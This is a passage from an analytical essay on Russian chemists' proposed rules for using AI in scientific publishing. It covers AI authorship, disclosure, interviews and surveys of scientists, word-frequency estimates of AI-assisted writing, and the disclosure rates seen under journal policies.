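The obvious candidates to adopt the rules are the journals that the paper's authors edit: Russian Chemical Reviews under Egorov, the Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry A under Tsivadze, and Ananikov's second journal. Rossiyskaya Gazeta presented the rules on 4 October as a proposal. In Kommersant on 26 October, Gorbunova said that people of all ages were using AI as they saw fit and that an exact science always needs rules. None of the press coverage, including that interview, reports that any journal has adopted these rules.

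Three weeks is not long for a journal to change its instructions to authors, so this silence is weak evidence of what the editors intend. Later changes to the instructions would still show whether journals are adopting the rules. If Egorov's journal doesn't add the rules to its requirements, other editors will have little reason to add them to theirs.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Ananikov gives the standard argument against AI authorship, that an author must accept responsibility and software can't. Kaebnick and fellow bioethics scholars say accountability is the usual reason for banning AI authors, and Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, found that every policy studied bars them on similar grounds. Under these policies, authors are people who have integrity, can take responsibility for accuracy and can be held accountable for their decisions.

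COPE's legal reasons also resemble Ananikov's, but COPE adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest. COPE holds the human authors liable for breaches of publication ethics, even in passages the tool produced, according to Oklahoma State University Library's *publisher policies* page.

One philosophical objection is that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. *When disclosure rules are not enough* sets out a 2025 version by Levy, who points out that in very large collaborations, often nobody can answer for the whole paper. In chemistry, a crystallographer who determined one structure and the chemist who did the synthesis may each be unable to defend the other's work, but journals list both as authors. If being unable to answer for the whole paper doesn't disqualify them, it can't be the reason for disqualifying the software.

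Marcin Mirończuk, who wrote *When disclosure rules are not enough*, replies that authors need to understand, justify and defend only the claims within their own contribution. He calls this capacity authorial warrant. The crystallographer has it for the structure. In his view, a language model has no authorial warrant because it can't understand or defend claims and isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

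The last part of this reply is the strongest. A chatbot can already defend a claim respectably when asked, and a journal editor can't tell whether it understands the claim. But it has no grant to suspend or degree to revoke, and no one can expect it to remember next year what it promised. That is enough to keep it from being the *only* author. Whether it should receive any credit is a separate question, and people in mathematics have begun to disagree about it openly.

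### The test case of mathematics

*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine in November 2026, described three practices. The AI company Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of mathematical papers, while its competitor OpenAI signs its own as a company. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, reserves credit for humans. It includes among the values of mathematics that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness.

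These papers contain serious mathematics. Late that November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, had verified both proofs.

Lean weakens one part of the responsibility argument. When a chemist reports a yield of 87 per cent, readers mostly have to trust the person who weighed the product. A reader who doubts a Lean proof can run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they can be punished. But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the article claims, and according to the Leiden Declaration, errors can hide in the translation between the two. Someone also has to credit earlier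 work. The declaration says that models often fail to cite the human mathematics they draw on.

OpenAI's practice mostly avoids COPE's legal objections, since a company can sign a licence, declare an interest and appear in court. It fits less well with the idea that an author understands the work, because a company's name doesn't tell the reader whom to ask about a particular step. Anthropic's byline identifies where the mathematics came from, but nobody named on it can answer a complaint, so a reader with one would have to contact the company anyway.

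Neither practice has changed the journals' rule. The links in Quanta's column lead to files that the companies posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where no editor controls the byline. According to AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, so a paper that lists Claude as its author would need a different byline before one of the society's journals could accept it. The editors' panel mentioned an alternative, the preprint platform AiraXiv, which is open to papers by both people and AI systems.

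Some mathematicians care less about who is named as author. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argued that the goal should be to expand public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He shares mathematicians' fears for their jobs but thinks many recent statements confuse those fears with this goal.

A byline shows who deserves credit and who will answer for mistakes, and the dispute arises because AI has separated the two. The responsibility argument settles who should answer for mistakes, but it gives no reason to hide or understate the model's part in the work. This changes little for the chemists at present, because their results depend on experiments that no proof checker can verify, and someone has to vouch for each of them. Their ban on AI co-authors is therefore better justified than the same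 ban in pure mathematics, provided that the disclosure statement honestly describes what the model did.

### Whether disclosure is the right requirement

Mirończuk doubts that such a statement can do this. "I used model X to suggest citations" records an activity, but not how the suggestions affected the author's judgment. He distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for deciding which claims, sources or methods count. The same request can be either. An author who asks for 50 possible references, reads them all and searches elsewhere has delegated a routine task. Another author who treats those 50 as the relevant literature has let the model shape the review, yet could truthfully write the same statement.

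VALENCE sorts uses of AI by task, which is awkward because one task can cover very different uses. "Structuring" may mean moving a paragraph or letting a chatbot decide which question a review should answer.

One response is to ask for more detail. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* would have authors describe AI's role down to individual sections and paragraphs, recording what kind of change it made, how it generated the text and how people evaluated the result. The opposite response is to ask for less. Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk summarises, would make disclosure compulsory only when the use is intentional and substantial, meaning that it affects the study's conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosure would be optional for editing, finding references and brainstorming. Most authors who only polish their English would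 then not have to disclose it, but disclosure would also be optional in Mirończuk's example of the 50 references.

A practical case of the same problem came up at the August 2026 editors' panel. An audience member had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges while formulating a statistical model, and could no longer reconstruct which had contributed what. Albert advised reporting exactly that. Minge Xie agreed that editors need an account of the process and of AI's role in the method, rather than a collection of prompts. Hswen disagreed because she considers the tool, version, prompts and dates essential for evaluating and reproducing the work. Mark Glickman, who chaired the discussion, added a statistical reason for reporting some detail. If an author tries many models and keeps the output that looks best, that selection can distort the result.

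Their broader reply to the criticism is that disclosure tells the editor what the system contributed and where to look, and doesn't have to prove good judgment. The editor and referees still have to judge the work, and the authors have to be able to defend it. Glickman conceded that after enough exchanges with the system, even an honest author may not know where their own reasoning ended.

According to the disclosure statement in the published account of the panel, for example, OpenAI's Codex helped to organise, draft and revise the manuscript, and the authors checked attributed remarks against the transcript. The article met the editors' own standard, but it might have been unacceptable under a strict reading of VALENCE, because drafting is not among the three tasks that the chemists name. Because the statement mentions the transcript, a reader who doubts a quotation knows to ask for it.

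The editors are right that disclosure is worth having, and Mirończuk doesn't want to abolish it either. But he would rather have authors confirm that they followed sound practices than list their tools. He suggests questioning authors live, without a model to help them, as one way to find out whether they understand their own claims. He admits that nobody has tested these ideas yet, and that an author who would lie about using a chatbot could also lie about following sound practices.

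The chemists' formula already includes such a confirmation in its line about human checking, which may also protect honest authors. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 American lay participants trusted a researcher who delegated work to a language model less than one who delegated it to a doctoral student, but they had no information about whether anyone had verified the output. Referees might react differently, and a sentence about checking may not be enough to reassure them. They can ask the author to explain a doubtful choice in replying to their reports, which tests the author's judgment more directly than any statement at the end of the article.

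## What Russian scientists say and what surveys report

The chemists say they wrote rules for something their colleagues were already doing. Yulia Gorbunova, explaining to Kommersant why it was time for rules, compared AI tools to vacuum cleaners and washing machines, which nobody gives up because they free up time for other things. She also recalled Ananikov telling a technology forum some years ago that people need to get ahead of events, which she takes to mean using the most advanced tools that science creates. She suggested that chemists came first because they create substances, which always makes them the most progressive.

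The comparison with a washing machine is a good argument against a ban. It doesn't help much in deciding which tasks an author should hand over, because AI, unlike a washing machine, can produce references that someone has to check.

Stepan Kalmykov told a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg on 4 December that AI formats his reports in "exactly five minutes", but that this doesn't apply to their content. RIA Novosti's headline described him as "admitting" it, a word that suggests the kind of disapproval colleagues told Ananikov they feared.

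Ananikov recommended AI tools well before he helped write rules for them. In *Will artificial intelligence (AI) replace chemists?* (2024), he saw little evidence that AI would replace experimental chemists in the foreseeable future. A synthetic chemist has to design experiments, purify the products, interpret spectra, allow for trace impurities and notice the unexpected, and few machines can do all of that in an ordinary laboratory. But he expected chemists who use AI well to surpass those who don't. He was making a prediction about research as a whole and didn't measure the advantage. If he is right, chemists will adopt AI without being ordered to. By October 2026 he was telling Vedeneeva that many scientists and teachers already used it, though less effectively than they could. He called it an assistant, or even a "digital co-expert", as long as people remember that it doesn't make scientific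 decisions for them.

Some Russian scientists see a larger role for AI. Alexander Sergeev, a former president of the Academy and now scientific director of the National Centre for Physics and Mathematics, told the news agency TASS in June 2026 that AI had begun to take part in creating new knowledge. Vorobyova (2026) reports in *Российский ученый заявил о новой роли ИИ в научных открытиях* ("Russian scientist describes AI's new role in scientific discoveries") that he described scientists who set the task, steer the work and reach new results by analysing the problem together with the system, and that he distinguished this from using AI as an ordinary tool.

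At the end of November, Rybakova (2026) interviewed the theoretical chemist Mikhail Medvedev for Tatar-Inform in *Лауреат премии Сбера* ("Sber prize winner"). The headline credits him with the view that AI proposes hypotheses scientists hadn't thought of. At school he had an idea for a reaction, but the reference book lacked the data he needed. He calculated them from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and found that the reaction wouldn't work. Chemists have been using AI for more than ten years to make such calculations faster and more accurate, which is unrelated to using it to polish prose. The setting was also favourable to AI, since the prize comes from Sber, the bank that develops the Russian chatbot GigaChat, and Medvedev was speaking to students in the prize's lecture programme.

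Sergeev and Medvedev were talking about research and the 24 chemists about articles, so they could all be right. But a good hypothesis eventually ends up in an article. If an AI system proposed a catalyst nobody in the laboratory had considered, and experiments confirmed that it worked, VALENCE would allow the chemists to publish because people tested the idea and drew the conclusion. An honest author would also say where the idea came from, but one who followed Ananikov's list of disclosures exactly could leave the system out.

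### Thirty interviews

For *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian science"), Streltsova, Yudin and colleagues (2026) chose interviewees more systematically than journalists, who tend to quote people with titles and prizes. The researchers, who work at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, used the Scopus database to find scientists with strong publication records. They sent personal invitations to almost 400 people, of whom 30 agreed to talk. They interviewed each scientist for about an hour between June and October 2025, then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

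Fourteen of the 30 were natural scientists, including five chemists and five biologists. The others came from the social sciences, medicine, engineering and the humanities. Twenty lived in Moscow. The group included two academicians, both chemists, and one corresponding member.

Thirty interviews can show which reasons scientists have for using or avoiding AI, but not how common each reason is. About 92 per cent of those invited didn't take part, and many who declined said they had no experience with AI or didn't feel expert enough. The 30 who took part are therefore probably keener on AI and more skilled with it than their colleagues. Even so, they described AI use in Russian science as limited and uneven, although they thought many scientists had tried it for simple tasks. Interviews are also a poor way to find misconduct, since a scientist who publishes unchecked chatbot text has little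 reason to mention it.

The respondents use general chatbots to correct grammar, format articles, translate into English, summarise papers and meetings, look up formulas and make a first search on an unfamiliar topic. They also use them for code, and one sociologist gets help with programs of 1,000 or 2,000 lines. Specialised models, by contrast, analyse research data. An astrophysicist used one to find the right kind of galaxy among six million, and a chemist's university has developed one that measures particles in electron micrographs.

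Most of the work on text would count as auxiliary under VALENCE, but some respondents also have chatbots draft introductions and methods sections. A chemist from Bashkortostan finds AI good at standard parts, such as the methods, that change little from one article to the next. These parts are dull to write, but in chemistry other laboratories follow the methods section, and the small changes are the important part. If chemists heated the mixture to 80 °C for the earlier article and to 95 °C for the new one, a chatbot working from the old text can easily leave the 80 in.

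None of the 30 scientists considered generated text usable without serious revision. A biologist complained that it sometimes reads as if a "cheerful idiot" had written it, and that the logic of its sentences is so unnatural that rewriting them is easier than editing. A mathematician was impressed by a chatbot's algebra until he tried the formula on a few numbers and got the wrong answer. When he asked whether it had forgotten to multiply or divide by something, the chatbot said it had. Testing a formula on simple numbers takes a minute, and authors could do it far more often.

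These errors came from 2025 models, and many respondents expected them to become rarer. They were more sceptical about AI's creativity. The chemist from Bashkortostan said that AI would never go beyond existing knowledge. That prediction looks hasty, because a year later AI systems proved that VP and VNP are different.

The interviews also reveal a disclosure problem that the chemists' rules don't address. According to the respondents, the people who use AI most are young and do tasks set by someone else. A senior biologist said that his students and postgraduates use it for him. The professor who approves a disclosure statement may therefore not know that a student's draft went through a chatbot, and only the student knows which passages need checking. A laboratory that adopts VALENCE should at least ask every co-author which tools they used before submitting an article.

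### Foreign services and confidential text

ChatGPT was the general AI service that respondents mentioned most often, followed by DeepSeek and Perplexity. The Russian services GigaChat and YandexGPT came fourth and fifth. Respondents complained that Russian models were poor at translating into English, editing and searching the web, and that they made things up more often than foreign ones. But a mathematician thought they handled requests in Russian quite well, and an engineer liked the text editor in one of them for grammar and punctuation. These are all impressions from 2025, and a proper comparison would have to give each service the same texts.

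The complaint about poor translation into English matters most for confidentiality. VALENCE permits translation, but the respondents prefer U.S. or Chinese services for it. Ananikov's own sample disclosure lists DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

Sanctions make this harder. An economist said her research institute can't pay for foreign services such as ChatGPT, so she and her colleagues use the free versions. An organisation that buys a corporate subscription can usually get a contract that limits what the provider stores and stops it from training models on the text. Free personal accounts come with standard terms, which often let the provider do more with the text. If an unpublished method leaked, a Russian institute without a contract would have little hope of a remedy from a foreign company.

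Authors can keep their text in Russia by using GigaChat or YandexGPT, but they still send it to a company. If the respondents are right, these models also translate worse, leaving authors more errors to find.

Institutes that can afford the hardware would do better to run an open model such as DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines. One medical researcher described a laboratory server with four graphics cards that cost a million roubles each. Because of export bans, new cards arrive by indirect routes about six months after they are ordered. Four of these cards can run a medium-sized open model, but not the largest ones, and one server could translate articles for a whole institute. An institute can therefore follow the confidentiality rule much more easily than a chemist working alone, but the chemists address their rules to authors, not institutes.

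Authors also need to know what counts as confidential. A physicist called this a grey area, saying that some documents clearly shouldn't go into a chatbot but that it is unclear where the boundary lies. Streltsova and colleagues include clearer rules on uploading among the legal measures that would help. An institute could start with its own short list of confidential material, such as patentable methods, partners' data and other people's manuscripts.

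### What they gain in English

The benefits are large enough to explain why scientists accept these risks. The same physicist used to pay for proofreading because readers could tell at once that a text wasn't by a native speaker. The physicist said this disadvantage relative to British and American authors has now disappeared. The chemist from Bashkortostan used to make a great many corrections to translations from Google or Yandex. With DeepSeek he makes at least ten, perhaps a hundred, times fewer. Some respondents consider AI's English better than a professional translator's.

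Streltsova and colleagues also report that respondents expect a better chance of publication in highly ranked foreign journals. Confirming this would take data on how many of the respondents' articles journals accepted before and after they began using AI. The chemist's count of corrections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the errors he noticed, and errors are harder to notice in a fluent translation than in a clumsy one.

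A medical researcher asks ChatGPT to check the academic English of a finished article and to list the rules behind its suggestions. This usefully slows him down, because he has to decide which suggestions to accept. It is much closer to the thorough editing that VALENCE requires than reading a new version and deciding it sounds fine.

### What they fear

The respondents mentioned benefits about ten times as often as risks, and mostly described the risks as hypothetical. Their most common fear was that scientists would lose the ability to think critically. Several had seen something like this in their students. One has a master's student who writes in ChatGPT-style bullet points even in a paper notebook and can't produce a connected text. A biologist argued more generally that people think through language, so scientists who leave writing to a machine will gradually lose a skill they need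 for their science. VALENCE offers little protection against this, because an author can follow all seven rules and still get out of practice.

A chemist from the Novosibirsk region would leave conclusions to people because, he said, far fewer papers would go beyond established ideas if scientists let AI decide what their results mean. Ananikov's reason is that somebody has to take responsibility. This is the safer basis for the rule because it doesn't depend on how original the system is, whereas the Novosibirsk chemist's argument becomes weaker if Medvedev is right about the hypotheses.

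The respondents also worried about the number of articles. An economist imagined a scientist under pressure to publish who writes 30 papers instead of ten, none of which anyone will read. Some respondents already have to review more manuscripts than before, often written with AI and below academic standards. The chemists' rules would improve such manuscripts if their authors followed them, but would not reduce their number.

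### Why they reject both bans and compulsion

The respondents thought it pointless to ban AI in science or to force scientists to use it. A sociologist said that everyone has a personal laptop and nobody can track what people do on it. Others argued that enforcement would cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing, that new tools would help people get around a ban, and that interference would restrict scientists' freedom. Forcing scientists to use AI also seems unnecessary, because all 30 respondents had started using it voluntarily and almost all had taught themselves. A mathematician said that hardly anyone attends the AI course at his university.

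They would rather scientists worked out the norms themselves. One biologist, a self-described conservative, expected enthusiasts and sceptics to reach a balance by arguing, and hoped they would not come to blows. VALENCE is close to what they asked for, since working scientists wrote it on their own initiative. They also asked for a legal definition of AI, courses for postgraduates, longer grants and help paying for subscriptions, which VALENCE cannot provide.

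Editors can't check most of VALENCE's rules, just as they can't check compliance with a ban, but honest authors lose less by following VALENCE. A ban takes a useful tool away only from those who obey it. VALENCE lets honest authors keep the tool if they do some checking, which they ought to do anyway, and add a sentence or two of disclosure. People are more likely to follow a rule like that without supervision.

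### How many scientists use AI

A larger survey by the same institute gives more useful percentages. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) ("About 85% of scientists use artificial intelligence in their work"), 85 per cent of roughly 1,200 scientists use AI, and 99 per cent of those use generative services. The newspaper adds that 68 per cent use these services at least once a week, including 35 per cent who do so daily, and mentions another 32 per cent separately. Since 68 and 32 add up to 100, these figures must refer to users of generative services. About 57 per cent of all the scientists surveyed therefore use generative AI at least once a week, including 29 per cent who use it daily.

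This survey result can be reconciled with the "limited" use that the interviewees described. A scientist who has a chatbot correct an abstract once a month counts as a user in the survey. The interviewees were judging how far AI had changed the way their fields work, and most of them were speaking about the summer of 2025. In a summary on the website CNews, *Эффекты применения генеративного ИИ в российской науке* (2026) ("Effects of generative AI in Russian science"), the institute contrasted noticeably faster work with the effect on final scientific results. Nezavisimaya Gazeta, in *Российская наука берет на вооружение цифровые мозги* (2026) ("Russian science adopts digital brains"), warned on the same day that high involvement with technology doesn't guarantee real results.

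These percentages also don't show how many authors disclose their use of AI. A scientist may say in a survey that they use a chatbot but not tell an editor, and Ananikov's uneasy colleagues sound like such people.

Figures for organisations look very different again. Streltsova and colleagues compiled them from Russian and EU statistics for 2024, with the change from 2023 in percentage points:

| Share of organisations using AI, 2024 | Russia | EU |
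|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 6.1% (−0.1) | 40.3% (+13.0) |
| Universities and other higher education | 14.8% (+3.1) | No matching figure |
| Professional, scientific and technical activities | No matching figure | 30.5% (+11.9) |
| Wider comparison group | 5.8% (−0.4) of organisations that use digital technologies | 13.5% (+5.5) of organisations in the business sector |

The EU and Russian figures cover different kinds of organisations, so they don't show that European science uses AI nearly seven times as much. The EU figures come from a survey of enterprises, so the "scientific organisations" in it are largely companies that do research, while the Russian ones include state institutes. The wider groups in the last row differ too, but comparing each side with its own wider group is somewhat safer. Scientific organisations in the EU were three times as likely to use AI as the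 business sector as a whole, while Russian ones were hardly more likely to use it than other organisations. AI use grew rapidly in the EU but did not grow among Russian scientific organisations.

Although 85 per cent of scientists use AI, only 6 per cent of scientific organisations do. The figures are from different dates, but the main reason for the gap is probably that an institute that hasn't bought or installed any AI can count as a non-user even if every chemist there has ChatGPT on a laptop. This is the worst arrangement for confidentiality, because the scientists use AI without their employers having signed a contract with a provider or set up a local model. Among scientific organisations in the EU that didn't use AI, the most common obstacle was concern about data confidentiality, although only 15.9 per cent mentioned it.

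Older international surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Nature surveyed 1,659 researchers, nearly half of whom developed or studied AI, and even in this group only 17 per cent used generative AI regularly. A year later, 76 per cent of the 2,345 researchers in an Oxford University Press survey used some kind of AI, but this included translation software, and only 43 per cent used chatbots. The Oxford sample consisted mostly of scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and nearly half of it was American, so comparing its 76 per cent with the Russian 85 per cent is a poor way to measure how fast AI use has grown.

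### What astronomers accept

The surveys above mostly count users. Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues (2026), in *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing*, asked astronomers what they considered acceptable. The journal Astronomy & Astrophysics published the results in June 2026, but the astronomers answered between 20 May and 16 June 2025. The survey went to 28,787 people who had written or co-written articles for the journal in the previous three years, and 2,944 people in 69 countries replied. They rated options from 1 to 5 and wrote almost 3,000 comments.

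The astronomers set nearly the same limits on AI as the Russian chemists. They strongly supported it for language editing and help with writing, and accepted it if it didn't alter the scientific content. They showed little support for using it to generate scientific content or for unrestricted use. In the comments, many wanted compulsory disclosure of the tool and its purpose, and a smaller group wanted tighter restrictions or a ban on generated text. Much like the scientists interviewed in Russia, many preferred education and clear policies to prohibitions that are hard to enforce. The astronomers also considered AI appropriate for analysing data, writing code and preparing figures, which the chemists' rules, as reported, don't mention.

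The two studies differ on age. The Russian interviewees described a clear divide between keen young scientists and disappointed older ones. When Alves and colleagues separated junior from senior astronomers, the juniors were only modestly more receptive to AI in editorial work, and the main results stayed the same. The survey is probably the better guide, because the astronomers answered for themselves while the Russians described their colleagues. Russian laboratories may still be more divided by age.

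If the 2,944 replies came from a random sample, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. But the respondents chose themselves, and that changes the calculation. Suppose that 80 per cent of them approved of some use of AI. If nothing is known about the other 25,843 people, the share among everyone invited could lie anywhere between

0.8 × 2,944 / 28,787 ≈ 8 per cent and (0.8 × 2,944 + 25,843) / 28,787 ≈ 98 per cent.

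The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end, but narrowing the range requires guessing about the people who didn't reply. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that active authors and people with vocal opinions are probably overrepresented. The Russian interviewees were recruited in a completely different way and held similar views, which gives the findings some support, although they too had volunteered to talk.

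Disclosing AI use well is also harder than approving of disclosure. Alves and colleagues disclosed that they had used language models to edit their article, summarise the 60,000 words of comments and help code the figures. They didn't name the models, though many of the astronomers they surveyed wanted authors to do so.

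## What measurements of published papers show

Surveys depend on what scientists are willing to admit, but researchers can also detect AI use in published articles. Language models use certain words more often than people do, and the difference is clear across thousands of texts. Researchers using this method have found plenty of evidence that AI use is already widespread, as the chemists' rules assume. Others have counted disclosure statements and found that authors almost never disclosed AI use in journals, at least until early 2025. In mathematics, however, disclosure became common within a few months in 2026.

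### How word counts become an estimate

The best-known of these words is "delve". Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 such words in six databases of scientific articles. Between 2022 and 2024, the use of "delve" grew by 1,500 per cent, "underscore" by 1,000 per cent and "intricate" by 700 per cent. These figures don't measure the share of articles that AI helped to write, because a word can become 16 times as common and still be missing from almost every article.

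To estimate the share of papers written with the help of language models, researchers compare how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared without them. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. It identified 379 words that suit any subject, such as "potential" and "these", and that became markedly more common in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) refined the method and applied it to the full text of 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025.

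The researchers calculate, for example, what share of abstracts contained the word "these" in each month from 2018 to 2022, fit a straight line to the results and extend it to December 2025. The line gives 33 per cent for that month, but the actual figure was 50 per cent. If nothing else changed how people write, AI must have affected at least 17 per cent of abstracts.

That minimum is too low, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, q the observed share containing the word, p the share expected from people writing alone, and r the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Then

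q = (1 − β) × p + β × r, which gives β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r directly, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β:

β ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

So at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help. Counting a single word still misses many AI-assisted abstracts, so Holzwarth and colleagues look for abstracts that contain at least one word from a larger set. With a good set, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains one, so r is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. They try sets of different sizes and keep the highest estimate that is statistically stable. For abstracts from December 2025, that estimate is 68 per cent.

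An editor can't use these measurements to determine whether AI helped write a particular article. If 68 per cent of abstracts had AI help, the equation implies that about 58 per cent of those contain "these", compared with 33 per cent of the rest. Finding the word in an abstract raises the probability that AI helped from 68 to 79 per cent, and not finding it lowers it to 57 per cent. Looking for more words doesn't solve the problem, because people also use them without AI. In 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot, 83 per cent of full papers already contained at least one word from the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries.

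The main weakness of the method is its assumption that human word use follows a straight line. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, and others may avoid "delve" because it has become embarrassing. Holzwarth and colleagues think that such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, which is plausible, but a small error in the line's prediction can change the estimate a great deal. With the set just mentioned, 95 per cent of papers contained a marker word in 2025, and the published estimate of 68 per cent implies that the line predicted about 84 per cent. If human authors had picked up enough of these words to raise the predicted share to 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50 per cent.

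The researchers also tested their method on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. Because they gave the method the correct human word frequencies, the simulation checks the arithmetic but not the straight line used to estimate those frequencies.

### How much of the literature AI has touched

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, which covered 1.12 million published papers and preprints (articles posted online before journal review) up to September 2024. Researchers using this method have a model generate text, measure its word frequencies, and estimate which mixture of human and AI text best matches the real articles. The result depends heavily on the model and the instructions it is given. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, two teams estimated the AI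 share at 18 and 35 per cent.

Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, compared how densely marker words appeared in full papers before and after 2022. The main estimates are:

| Study and texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | No figure | At least 14% | No figure |
| Liang and colleagues, computer science abstracts | No figure | 22% (September) | No figure |
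| Liang and colleagues, Nature portfolio abstracts | No figure | 9% (September) | No figure |
| Siler, full papers from four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, full biomedical papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Kobak and colleagues' 14 per cent is a simple gap, like the 17 points for "these", so it doesn't contradict the later estimate of 31 per cent for the same year. Estimates are higher for full papers than for abstracts because full papers give authors more places to use AI. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 89 per cent for full papers in December 2025 alone. Even if that figure is well off, AI use would still be widespread, but the figure includes papers in which a chatbot rewrote only two paragraphs as well as those it wrote entirely.

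In random 255-word extracts from December 2025, AI help was estimated at 68 per cent for the Discussion and 32 per cent for the Methods. The higher figure might worry the 24 chemists, since authors interpret their results in the Discussion. But the chemists allow an author to translate a finished Discussion with DeepSeek, and forbid having a chatbot think it up. Both could leave the same marker words, so word counts can't be used to tell them apart.

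Holzwarth and colleagues sorted the papers by the first author's country and estimated AI use in 2025 at 37 per cent where most people speak English natively and 72 per cent elsewhere. The estimates were 85 per cent for South Korea, 82 for China, 78 for Iran, 67 for Turkey, 48 for Poland and 28 for Britain. The British figure, which has a standard error of seven percentage points, is shaky because 91 per cent of British papers already contained one of the words in 2022, which left little room for an increase.

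Russia isn't among the 20 countries with published estimates. Siler found that economic development and closeness to English were key predictors of differences between regions. Language alone would suggest a figure for Russian authors well above the English-speaking group's 37 per cent, but the figures for Poland and Iran differ too much to support a more precise estimate.

The biomedical collection also represents chemistry poorly. Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with separate Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections, whereas many chemists combine the last two. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is a rougher but more relevant guide. It reports the largest increase in AI text in the physical sciences, a broad group that includes chemistry.

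Word counts miss any use of AI that leaves no trace in the wording. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, including chemists, who had joined a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. An author could therefore take the idea for an article from a chatbot and still write every word unaided. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, published the study, and the scientists had signed up for the plan, so the findings can't show how common these uses are among scientists in general.

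### More papers in better English

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens after scientists start using language models. In preprints posted to three large repositories between January 2018 and June 2024, they found that the models sped up the production of manuscripts and lowered barriers for authors who aren't native English speakers. Users also found a wider range of earlier literature.

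The main problem with these measurements is that scientists choose when to start using a chatbot. A chemist who has just finished two years of experiments has several papers to write, which is a good reason both to try a chatbot and to post more preprints. If we simply compared that chemist's output before and after, we would attribute to the chatbot papers that were coming anyway. The data also end in mid-2024, so we can learn little from them about the much better models that chemists use now.

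The gain in English is easier to see. In 2022, 92 per cent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words, compared with 79 per cent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the gap had almost closed, at 96 and 95 per cent. Many of the words are less common English vocabulary, such as "exacerbating", so the earlier gap probably reflected years of language learning. This fits the Russian physicist's remark that the old disadvantage had gone. It doesn't show that the papers explain their chemistry better or that the translations are accurate.

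Kusumegi and colleagues warn in the preprint of their article that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of quality while the number of manuscripts is rising. Editors therefore have to read more submissions closely.

### What journal policies changed

He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject by citations. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 didn't mention it. They then estimated the proportion of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025, with a method similar to Liang and colleagues'. The proportion grew at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

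In their title, He and Bu call this a failure to curb AI-assisted writing, which is a little unfair to the journals. Nearly all the policies allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so there was no reason for use to fall. Authors also often write an article before choosing a journal, and may send it to another after a rejection. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers in the "policy" group came out before the journal had one.

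He and Bu's count of disclosures is more troubling for the chemists. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

The true rate of disclosure was probably higher, because He and Bu looked for statements in the Methods and Acknowledgments, while many journals ask for one in a separate section before the references. But even if they had missed nine statements out of ten, the rate in early 2025 would have been only about 4 per cent, far below any estimate of AI use. The other 39 authors in each 40 did not necessarily break a rule, since some had only polished their English and some journals don't ask for a statement about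 that. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough*, more than 90 per cent of the 5,229 academics in a Nature survey considered editing and translation with AI acceptable under at least some conditions. People may not think to disclose something they regard as ordinary.

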